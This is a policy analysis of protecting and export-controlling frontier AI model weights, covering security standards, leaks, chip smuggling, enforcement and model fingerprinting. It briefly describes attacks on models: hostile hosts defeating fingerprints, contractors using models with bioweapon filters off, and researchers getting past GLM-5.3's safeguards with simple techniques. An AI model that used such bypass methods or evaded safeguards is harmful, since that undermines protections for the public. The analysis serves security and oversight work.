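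Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the new version covers insider threats and names RAND's SL4 in its advice to the industry. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments, including one to a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them. The company fears that it would otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. It also describes its roadmap goals as public but "not hard commitments".

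In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. The company also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

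Isolating the weights completely has proved harder. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It hadn't concentrated on physical security to match, and has since added data center security to a list of improvements due by July 2027.

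From these descriptions, Anthropic seems to be around SL3, with some measures from higher levels, but this is a guess based on the company's own account. Work on SL5 is at an early stage elsewhere too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements for data centers.

### The security conditions in the 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further than any of these voluntary policies when it wrote security conditions into the 2025 rule. A company could use License Exception AIA for weights only if the recipient's facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with those paragraphs, but it never enforced the rule.

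According to the text archived by AGORA, paragraph 14 required the data center's operator to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest security baseline in the program through which US agencies approve cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The operator also had to give the weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and to install tamper detection.

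In paragraph 15, which dealt specifically with AI, BIS required operators to store covered weights on dedicated devices, log how people used the system, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights.

Paragraph 18 required an operator to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data center. The operator was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another country under a US arms embargo, or for a company on certain US blacklists. Someone who had worked for an ordinary Chinese company could get access after extra checks. BIS based these exclusions on employment history, not nationality, which would have let a foreign data center employ Chinese engineers. The operator also needed a continuing program to detect insider threats.

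RAND recommends dedicated devices and an insider threat program at SL3, and FedRAMP High at SL4. BIS left out other SL4 measures, including hardware-enforced output limits and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. A compliant facility would probably have fallen between SL3 and SL4. This level of security is demanding for a bank in Tokyo that wants to run its own copy of a model, but it isn't designed to stop a top-priority operation by a major state.

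The conditions also had a large gap. They mainly protected copies sent abroad, which an export agency has reason to focus on, but a thief can take whichever copy is easiest to reach. If the hypothetical company kept its weights in Virginia and didn't seek special status for foreign data centers, the rule did not require it to guard them. The Tokyo bank would have needed guards, annual assessments and staff vetting for its copy, while the developer could have kept the original on a researcher's laptop.

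### One terabyte in six months

Paragraph 15 required the operator to examine every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, decide how fast each one needed to send out data to do its job, and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict the interface to a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for asking the model questions or fine-tuning it.

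For the one-terabyte model, the calculation is simple. Six months is about 182.5 days, or 15.8 million seconds:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is 63 kilobytes per second, or about half a megabit, which is slower than almost any home broadband connection. At four bytes per token, it is roughly 16,000 tokens per second. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens per second for each user, 320 people receiving answers at the same time would generate that much text.

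A large service exceeds this many times over. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its API was handling 6 billion tokens per minute, or 100 million per second. If a tenth of those were answers, all from one model, the service would send out 40 megabytes per second, equal to the one-terabyte file every seven hours. A developer couldn't get below the six-month rate without closing almost all of its business.

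BIS didn't require that. A public chatbot already works through a narrow API that returns answers, and even millions of answers don't amount to a copy of the weights unless someone makes the API return something it shouldn't. So for the public service, the test mostly required the operator to review the API thoroughly and secure it against such extraction.

The test would have changed much more for a data center's own staff. An engineer with an ordinary remote connection to a server can easily move more than 63 kilobytes per second. The operator would have had to replace that kind of access with restricted tools, even for trusted people. RAND gives similar advice at SL3. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give its researchers tools without direct access to weights and to require a second employee's approval for temporary access.

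Applying the test to each interface separately was a weakness. Ten interfaces each sending 60 kilobytes per second would all pass, but together they could send out a terabyte in 19 days. The threshold also depends on file size, so an operator would have to recalculate it for every version of the model it stored. If the company compressed the model to 500 gigabytes, for example, the permitted rate would fall by half.

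RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they were extremely useful and that developers could adopt them without much inconvenience. Others expected them to be ineffective and to seriously harm legitimate work. No facility ever had to comply with paragraph 15, so BIS's version did not settle the argument.

### Two leaks of weights

RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers, whose applications it considered case by case. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan for anyone to download.

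The second case involved Mistral. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leaked file.

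In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders. Mistral's leak came from a customer's employee, and Meta's is usually attributed to one of the approved recipients. This is modest evidence that having more lawful copies raises the risk of a leak, though both companies were fairly relaxed about distributing these models and leading closed-weight developers are much stricter now. An export rule like the one in 2025 wouldn't have helped, because LLaMA's largest version took about 5.5×10^23 operations to train, less than 1 percent of BIS's threshold.

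### Losses of know-how, documents and access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department said he had taken details of Google's AI chips and of the systems that connect thousands of them into supercomputers, but the charges didn't concern model weights.

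While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and then founded another. Google had hired him in 2019, before either event, so checks on his employment history, like those in paragraph 18, might have found nothing. A continuing insider program would have had a better chance of detecting his activities. He also didn't need a foreign purchase or license agreement to get the documents, so officials screening such deals would not have come across him.

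Much of what Ding took was technical know-how, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains why that is harder to protect than weights. Weights are a single large file that a company can restrict access to, but a useful training technique may exist in code, messages and employees' memories, and a person can explain some techniques in a short conversation. A thief with weights could use the model at once, while a competitor with Ding's documents would still have had to build the chips and train a model.

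Two incidents in 2026 involved leaked information about Anthropic's models and unauthorized access to them. In March, leaked documents described an unreleased Mythos model (Curry 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*). In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had used models without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, without the filters that block dangerous biological answers. The contractors didn't take any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could not have done so if they had stolen a copy of the weights.

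### What the absence of reported thefts can show

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed-weight model's weights. Bengio and colleagues had found no such case by December 2025, and none has been widely reported since.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that states have not stolen model weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders also often stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and a state that wanted to use a stolen model for intelligence work would have strong reason to keep it secret.

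The developer might keep quiet too, because announcing a theft could lose it customers and investors, and the law doesn't always require an announcement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But as enacted, a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition, under which unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident whatever happened afterwards. Governments would learn much more about the problem under that definition.

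The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against theft by people who want money or attention. Someone who stole a leading model to embarrass its developer would publish it, and a criminal gang might demand a ransom or try to sell copies. The LLaMA leak became public almost immediately.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that someone has stolen a leading model. If a theft by a state had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 28 percent. If a theft by a publicity-seeking hacker had a 90 percent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower it to about 4 percent.

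### Whether screening lowers the risk

Most of these cases didn't involve a deal that an official could have screened. Ding was an employee, and the people who used Mythos Preview without permission worked for Anthropic's suppliers. Meta and Mistral, however, had shared copies of their weights, and theirs are the only two cases in which weights leaked.

Having more copies of the weights can make a leak much more likely. If each outside holder has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 10 percent with 10 holders and 39 percent with 50. If requiring better security halved each holder's risk, the figure for 50 holders would fall to about 22 percent. Real holders differ, and one careless customer could pose more risk than all the others combined, which is a reason to examine recipients individually.

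Keeping the weights in fewer places has no real drawback for secrecy. A developer loses control of its model as soon as a thief gets any one copy. When officials refuse a customer its own copy and the customer uses an API instead, there are fewer copies to steal, and the remaining ones don't become more valuable because each already contains the whole model.

The benefit is limited now because leading closed-weight developers give few outsiders a copy. Los Alamos has one, and Apple may have had one. Most of the copies outside a developer's own buildings are probably in data centers that it rents to serve its customers. AIA would have allowed an American developer to keep most of these copies, so the security conditions would have protected them more than any refusal. Under AGORA's text, companies with validated end user status could store covered weights only in favored places or, outside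 embargoed countries, in secure facilities run by companies from favored places.

A refusal could also lead the Shanghai company or its government to steal the hypothetical model's weights. There is no public evidence that this has happened with an AI model. A government prepared to steal weights would have good reason to do so even if they were for sale, since a stolen copy costs less than a license and comes without restrictions. An ordinary foreign company that was refused a copy would probably use an open-weight model, or perhaps distillation, rather than risk prosecution. State-backed buyers could plausibly steal more as a result of refusals, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit of keeping copies away from them.

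Investment screening also helps protect weights. RAND's list of attacks includes using influence over an organization to get access, even with the organization's approval. A foreign investor with a board seat could press a developer to share files or hire a particular person. CFIUS can block such an investment or attach conditions, but its power over minority stakes in AI developers has shrunk since BIS removed the entry for weights from its export control list.

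Screening probably lowers the risk of leaks from foreign customers but does little to prevent theft from developers, who hold the newest and most valuable weights. A government worried about such theft would do better to set security requirements for developers, whether or not they export anything. The think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. This would be slow and expensive, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce developers' productivity the most. But it would protect developers' own copies of the weights, which the 2025 rule left almost entirely to the developers to secure.

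## Whether controls on weight transfers can be enforced

A control on weights can restrain lawful customers more than thieves, but a customer might still pass on its copy. Suppose BIS has a control like ECCN 4E091 in force again. The Tokyo bank buys its copy of the one-terabyte model legally, and a manager there later sends the file to a partner in Thailand. Ideally, BIS would learn of the plan in time to stop it. Otherwise, BIS can hold the bank accountable only if it notices the transfer, recognizes the Thai partner's model as the same one, and proves that the bank sent it. The penalty must then be severe enough to deter other customers.

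BIS has faced a similar task with advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chips are bulky and have serial numbers, so they ought to be easier to control than a file.

### How AI chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started from public allegations, which add up to nearly 300,000, then adjusted for false accusations and undetected smuggling. Its guess that about a quarter of diversion comes to light is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. A different guess would change the total a lot, but a second calculation, from the number of sellers in China and the size of their orders, gave a similar answer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025)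 estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology through a company in Southeast Asia. A former contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). According to the indictment, the group falsified records and set up dummy servers with serial numbers attached to fool auditors. The same month, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company in a separate case (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

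By November 2025, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

### Learning of a transfer in advance

BIS learns of a lawful export because the exporter has to apply for a license, but the two parties to an onward transfer may be the only people who know about it. BIS therefore expects sellers to look for warning signs, and the EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A seller who deliberately avoids finding out can still be liable.

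In its November 2026 chip rule, BIS requires exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, and to continue doing so after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that a license requirement can arise later if a data center starts providing Chinese companies with computing power above a set level, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original deal. A rule for weights could similarly apply to each new holder of the file. BIS also attached conditions in January 2026 when it agreed to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists third-party testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

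Sellers can use such checks to identify a buyer, but a smuggler can buy through someone respectable. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some US-based, Chinese-owned companies had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

A developer selling copies of its weights could screen buyers more thoroughly than a chip company can, because it would have few customers and could spend months investigating each one. It still couldn't know what a customer's next owner will want, or which manager will need money in two years and might sell the weights.

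### Seeing the file move

Customs officers can inspect a crate of servers, but no one inspects model weights sent over a network, and US trade rules exempt electronic transmissions from the export declarations required for goods. A network company might notice a terabyte of data leaving a bank, but banks routinely send backups of that size, and encryption hides the contents.

Comparing the chips on site with the chips imported revealed the gap in Megaspeed's stock. That method doesn't work for weights, because sending a copy leaves the original in place. After the manager sends the file to Thailand, an inspector in Tokyo would still find the bank's one licensed copy. The alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case needed dummy servers to show auditors, but the bank could show them the original file. BIS could have an officer check the access logs, but the bank keeps those logs.

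Chip smugglers also have to make repeated shipments. If each shipment carries a 5 percent chance of discovery, officials have a 64 percent chance of discovering at least one of 20. If they find out halfway through, they can stop the rest. BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before prosecutors brought charges. With weights, the manager takes the 5 percent risk only once, because a single transfer gives the partner the whole model.

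### Copies the customer can't read

A developer could get around much of this by using confidential computing, so that the customer never has a readable copy. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer's data center.
2. A processor there sends a signed message proving what hardware it is and what software it is running.
3. The developer checks the message and releases a decryption key to that processor.
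4. The processor decrypts the weights inside protected memory and answers the customer's questions.

The bank can use the model but has no usable file to send to Thailand. The developer can also issue keys that expire, so a copy stops working unless someone renews its key. That would weaken a main premise of the case for screening, that nobody can recall weights once they are out.

Confidential computing protects weights much better against a manager copying them to a portable drive than against a state. Whoever owns the building has unlimited, unsupervised access to the machine, and researchers with physical access have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors. Confidential computing also doesn't stop a customer from using the model's answers to distill it.

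Some customers would refuse the arrangement. A foreign government that wants its own copy because of what happened in June 2026 would object to one that an American company can switch off. A network with no outside connection, such as the classified one at Los Alamos, would need another way to renew its keys.

### Telling whether one model comes from another

Suppose the Thai partner starts selling a chatbot that seems very similar to the hypothetical model. Investigators can easily recognize an exact copy by computing a short code from each file and comparing the codes. But changing a single weight changes the code, and the partner will probably have fine-tuned or compressed the model.

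Researchers have developed fingerprints that are supposed to survive such changes. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them on 56 open-weight models from seven families. Each family included original models and versions that had been fine-tuned, quantized or merged with other models. The researchers knew how the models were related, so they could count each method's mistakes.

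| Method | What it compares | Related pairs it recognized | Unrelated pairs it cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that survive reordering | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal states at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to sets of concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Patterns of attention between words | 100% | 28.6% |
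| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

Most methods faced 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. PCS can't read the quantized models, so its test was slightly smaller.

At its usual threshold, REEF identified every pair of related models but also labeled every unrelated pair as related. A prosecutor who relied on such a test would therefore accuse developers who had trained their models independently. Tang and colleagues attribute the false matches partly to a statistical bias and partly to similarities in how separately trained models represent the same text. Correcting the bias helped but didn't solve the problem.

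TrFP, the team's own method, measures change instead. It runs 200 test sentences through both models and records how far each layer shifts a model's internal state, relative to the size of that state:

shift at layer l = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ ÷ ‖h(l)‖

Here h(l) is the list of numbers entering layer l, and the bars mean its length as a vector. TrFP also records how the shift differs from the one at the previous layer, and how far the state has moved since the start. It then scores how closely the two models' patterns match. A score of 0.5 or more counts as evidence that one model derives from the other.

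Unrelated pairs averaged 0.25. Modified models stayed well above the line:

| Change to the model | Average TrFP score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.9996 |
| Pruning (removing parts of the model) | 0.91 |
| Quantization | 0.88 |
| Merging with other models | 0.81 |

The methods that compare weights were less reliable after heavy retraining. One model was trained on 700 billion more tokens than its parent, and the pair's ICS score was 0.02, which would have wrongly indicated that the two were unrelated.

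TrFP made no errors in 672 unrelated pairs, but its true rate of false matches could still be about 0.4 percent, or higher, because the pairs come from only seven families. That rate would be acceptable for testing one model already suspected for other reasons, but an investigator who tested 100,000 published models might get 400 false matches. The largest model in the accuracy tests had 14 billion parameters, so the tests don't show how well the method works on a model with a trillion.

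The owner also has to keep the test sentences secret. When Tang and colleagues let an attacker train a model to evade detection, the score on the owner's private sentences stayed above 0.5, but on sentences the attacker knew it fell toward −1. A defendant in court would want to see the sentences, but the owner could probably use a fresh set next time, since TrFP separated one model family from the others on all five datasets the team tried.

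TrFP requires access to a model's internal states. Investigators can use a court order to get that access from an American company, but they can't get it from a foreign intelligence agency that runs its copy in private, and they may never learn that the copy exists.

### When investigators see only the answers

If the Thai partner sells access through an API and won't cooperate, investigators have to work from the model's output. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces specially constructed prompts for this and a statistical procedure for deciding whether one model derives from another.

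Identifying a model's exact parent is harder. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 prompts to 32 open-weight models and compared the words each model ranked as most likely to come next, mainly as read from a layer near the end of the network. The overlap between a compressed model and its original was 0.92 at 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits. The closest pair of different models scored 0.81, so the margin at 4 bits was thin.

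Models fine-tuned from a known base had an average overlap of 0.39 with it. Models that shared no weights but had trained on identical data averaged 0.48. Each average comes from only three pairs, but the higher score for shared data would make it harder for a prosecutor to use overlap as evidence of a weight transfer, because training on the same data as someone else isn't an export violation.

Wu and colleagues also tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing open-weight models on answers from its R1 model. The fingerprint ranked the true parent in the top two candidates every time, but first only once. In one case, the top-ranked candidate was another R1-trained model built on a different base. Anyone relying on an output test could therefore confuse distillation with copying, although a control on weights covers only copying.

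The person running the model may also try to defeat the fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, showed that a hostile host could defeat ten fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a fingerprint based on how a model refuses requests. This fingerprint survived fine-tuning, quantization and merging but was vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. Anyone who takes weights to misuse them already has reason to break that training.

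Fingerprints are therefore most useful against a company that publishes or sells a copied model and could be harmed by a court case. They help little against secret use, which security officials fear most.

### Proving who sent it

A match would show that the Thai model descends from the hypothetical company's weights, but if ten customers have copies, it wouldn't show which one leaked. To identify the customer, the developer has to put a different mark in each copy, as Mistral may have done with the watermarked model that a customer's employee leaked. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that fingerprints inserted by its method survived quantization, and that most of the models kept them after fine-tuning on two public datasets. Those datasets are much smaller than the 700 billion tokens in Tang and colleagues' hardest case.

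A mark that points to the bank doesn't prove that the bank sent the file. The bank can say that hackers took it, and that may be true. BIS could avoid much of this difficulty by attaching license conditions whose violation is easier to prove. For example, it could require the bank to keep tamper-resistant logs, admit inspectors and report a loss within days. A missing log would then be a violation, no matter who moved the file.

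### Proving which chips trained a model

Jurisdiction over models trained abroad is also hard to prove. In the 2025 rule, BIS claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign laboratories trained on controlled chips, but a finished weight file contains no reliable record of which chips were used. Each weight is a number that either an Nvidia or a Huawei chip could have produced. Fingerprinting can link a model to the one it was derived from, but it can't identify the hardware used in training.

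To show which chips trained a model, BIS would have to rely on purchase records, cloud invoices, data center logs or witnesses. The French laboratory in the earlier example would have bought its chips openly and left plenty of evidence. A Shanghai laboratory using smuggled chips would hide them to avoid exposing the smuggling. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, the paperwork is false or missing where BIS would most need it. A laboratory could also use several kinds of chip and dispute which ones had done the training.

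Developers sometimes disclose which chips they used to train a model. DeepSeek, for example, said in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Companies would probably stop publishing such details if the US government used them to claim control over the weights.

### Staff and fines

BIS is a small agency with a long control list. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, and that the agency had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed. Torres Trade Law reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler says investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle.

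The administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million in 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* says the request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 40 more officers abroad, and 38 engineers who could help with licensing decisions and serve as technical witnesses. A case that relied on fingerprint scores would need such engineers.

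Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Lutnick's argument that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That may be true for chips, but weights would produce few cases and might produce no fines for years, so the argument is a poor reason to expect much attention to them. More funding also doesn't guarantee enforcement. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports former officials' allegations that the department failed to act on evidence it already had.

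A criminal conviction for violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The maximum civil fine is a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration were "anemic", but the record is more mixed. In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of hard drives. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip design tools, agreed to pay more than $140 million for roughly $45 million of sales to a Chinese military university. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) says that penalties are rising and that pending bills could raise fines further, while the government has cut back on training companies to comply.

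How well a fine deters violations depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in four, as Epoch AI assumes for chips, a fine of twice the sale price costs a violator half the sale price on average. The fine would have to exceed four times the price to make the sale unprofitable. This matters more for weights than for chips, because a copy of the weights costs almost nothing to make, so nearly the whole price is profit.

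The threat of prison is more likely to deter a manager, while the threat of losing access to American technology is more likely to deter a bank. A customer that wants to buy future models has a strong reason not to be caught giving away the current one. Both threats do little to deter a buyer that wants one model for a military project and never expects to buy another.

Penalties also come late. Cadence settled in 2025, ten years after its illegal sales began, but a leading model may keep its lead for less than a year.

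### A few developers or many holders

The best argument that BIS could enforce a control on weights is that few companies have leading closed-weight models. Journalists found between 70 and 100 distributors in China's chip market, but BIS would have to watch only a handful of developers, which already want to keep their weights secret. These developers also have government contracts and investors to lose, and their executives want to avoid prison. Anthropic disagreed with Lutnick's order in June 2026 but switched off both models within hours, which a smuggling network would not do.

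The need for machines to run a copied model helps supporters' case less than it first appears. BIS's new rule on data centers applies above 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. The one-terabyte model fits on eight H200s, which have about 1 percent of that processing performance and would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers.

The best argument on the other side is that the likely offenders are customers and employees, not developers. Super Micro is a large company with a great deal to lose, yet prosecutors say that its co-founder and a sales manager took part in a $2.5 billion scheme. The company isn't a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know. That is easy to believe, and it is a problem for enforcement because a company's fear of punishment doesn't control everyone who works there. International Center for Law &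 Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* goes further and compares AI to malware, "hard to contain, easy to adapt". It favors monitoring and securing the systems through which people use models instead.

The malware comparison fits a published model well, but not one that exists only on its developer's servers and at two or three customer sites. BIS has a realistic chance of controlling the first sale of such a model. Its chance of control shrinks with every customer who gets a readable copy, because BIS has no good way to see what that customer does next. If officials approve a sale, they would be wise to insist on locked hardware or a data center run by a provider that American courts can reach, because they would have almost no way to verify a customer's promise not to share the file.

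## How much time a control on weights buys

Even if BIS stopped every sale it wanted to stop, it would only delay a determined buyer. A Shanghai company that can't get the one-terabyte model from its developer may find an equally good one elsewhere before long, and from then on the refusal achieves nothing. Whether refusing was worthwhile depends largely on how soon that happens.

### Measuring the delay

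A simple subtraction gives a rough figure:

delay = time until the buyer's first equivalent substitute − time the transfer would have taken

Suppose the developer could hand over the weights today, and that if BIS refuses, the Shanghai company can expect a distilled copy in four months and an equal open-weight model in six. The company needs only one of them, so the refusal delays it by four months, or by three if installing the original would have taken a month.

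The delay depends heavily on what counts as an equivalent model. A distilled copy might write ordinary software as well as the original but be much worse at breaking into networks. If the buyer wanted the model for hacking, the copy isn't a substitute and the delay is six months. If there is an even chance that the copy will be good enough, the expected delay is five months.

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones can't be used directly in this formula, because researchers usually count from the closed model's release and a buyer may ask for the weights later. If the lag is six months and the model came out two months ago, a refusal gains only four months. An unreleased model would give the buyer a longer lead, since rivals can't yet study or copy its answers.

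BIS would also have to refuse each new model. If it did, the buyer would stay about four months behind for as long as the policy lasted, which is worth more than delaying one delivery.

### How far open-weight models trail

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

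| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026. Its score equaled that of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Anyone without access to Fable 5.1's weights therefore waited 64 days for an open-weight model of equal ability. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. No open-weight model had yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

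Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, got a similar figure of 4.4 months from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In that data, closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress sped up, the same lead in months would mean a bigger difference in ability.

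The US government's testers at CAISI have found larger gaps. In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, released in June, matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On its scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91 percent chance if it were 400 points better.

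One reason for the disagreement is the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

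All three models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't show much of a gap between them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer could have trained on the questions. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

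Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Comparisons over long periods are therefore unreliable. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap has probably narrowed since, but some of the apparent narrowing may come from the benchmarks used.

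### The gap in hacking ability

For a control meant to protect security, a model's skill at dangerous tasks matters more than its overall score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

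In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 separate hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI relies less on the network result because it has few such simulations. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

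In late July, open-weight developers did not yet seem able to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking skills had jumped in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's new model performed significantly below the leaders. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for top US models.

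Three weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks without human help, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do about five months earlier. They got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

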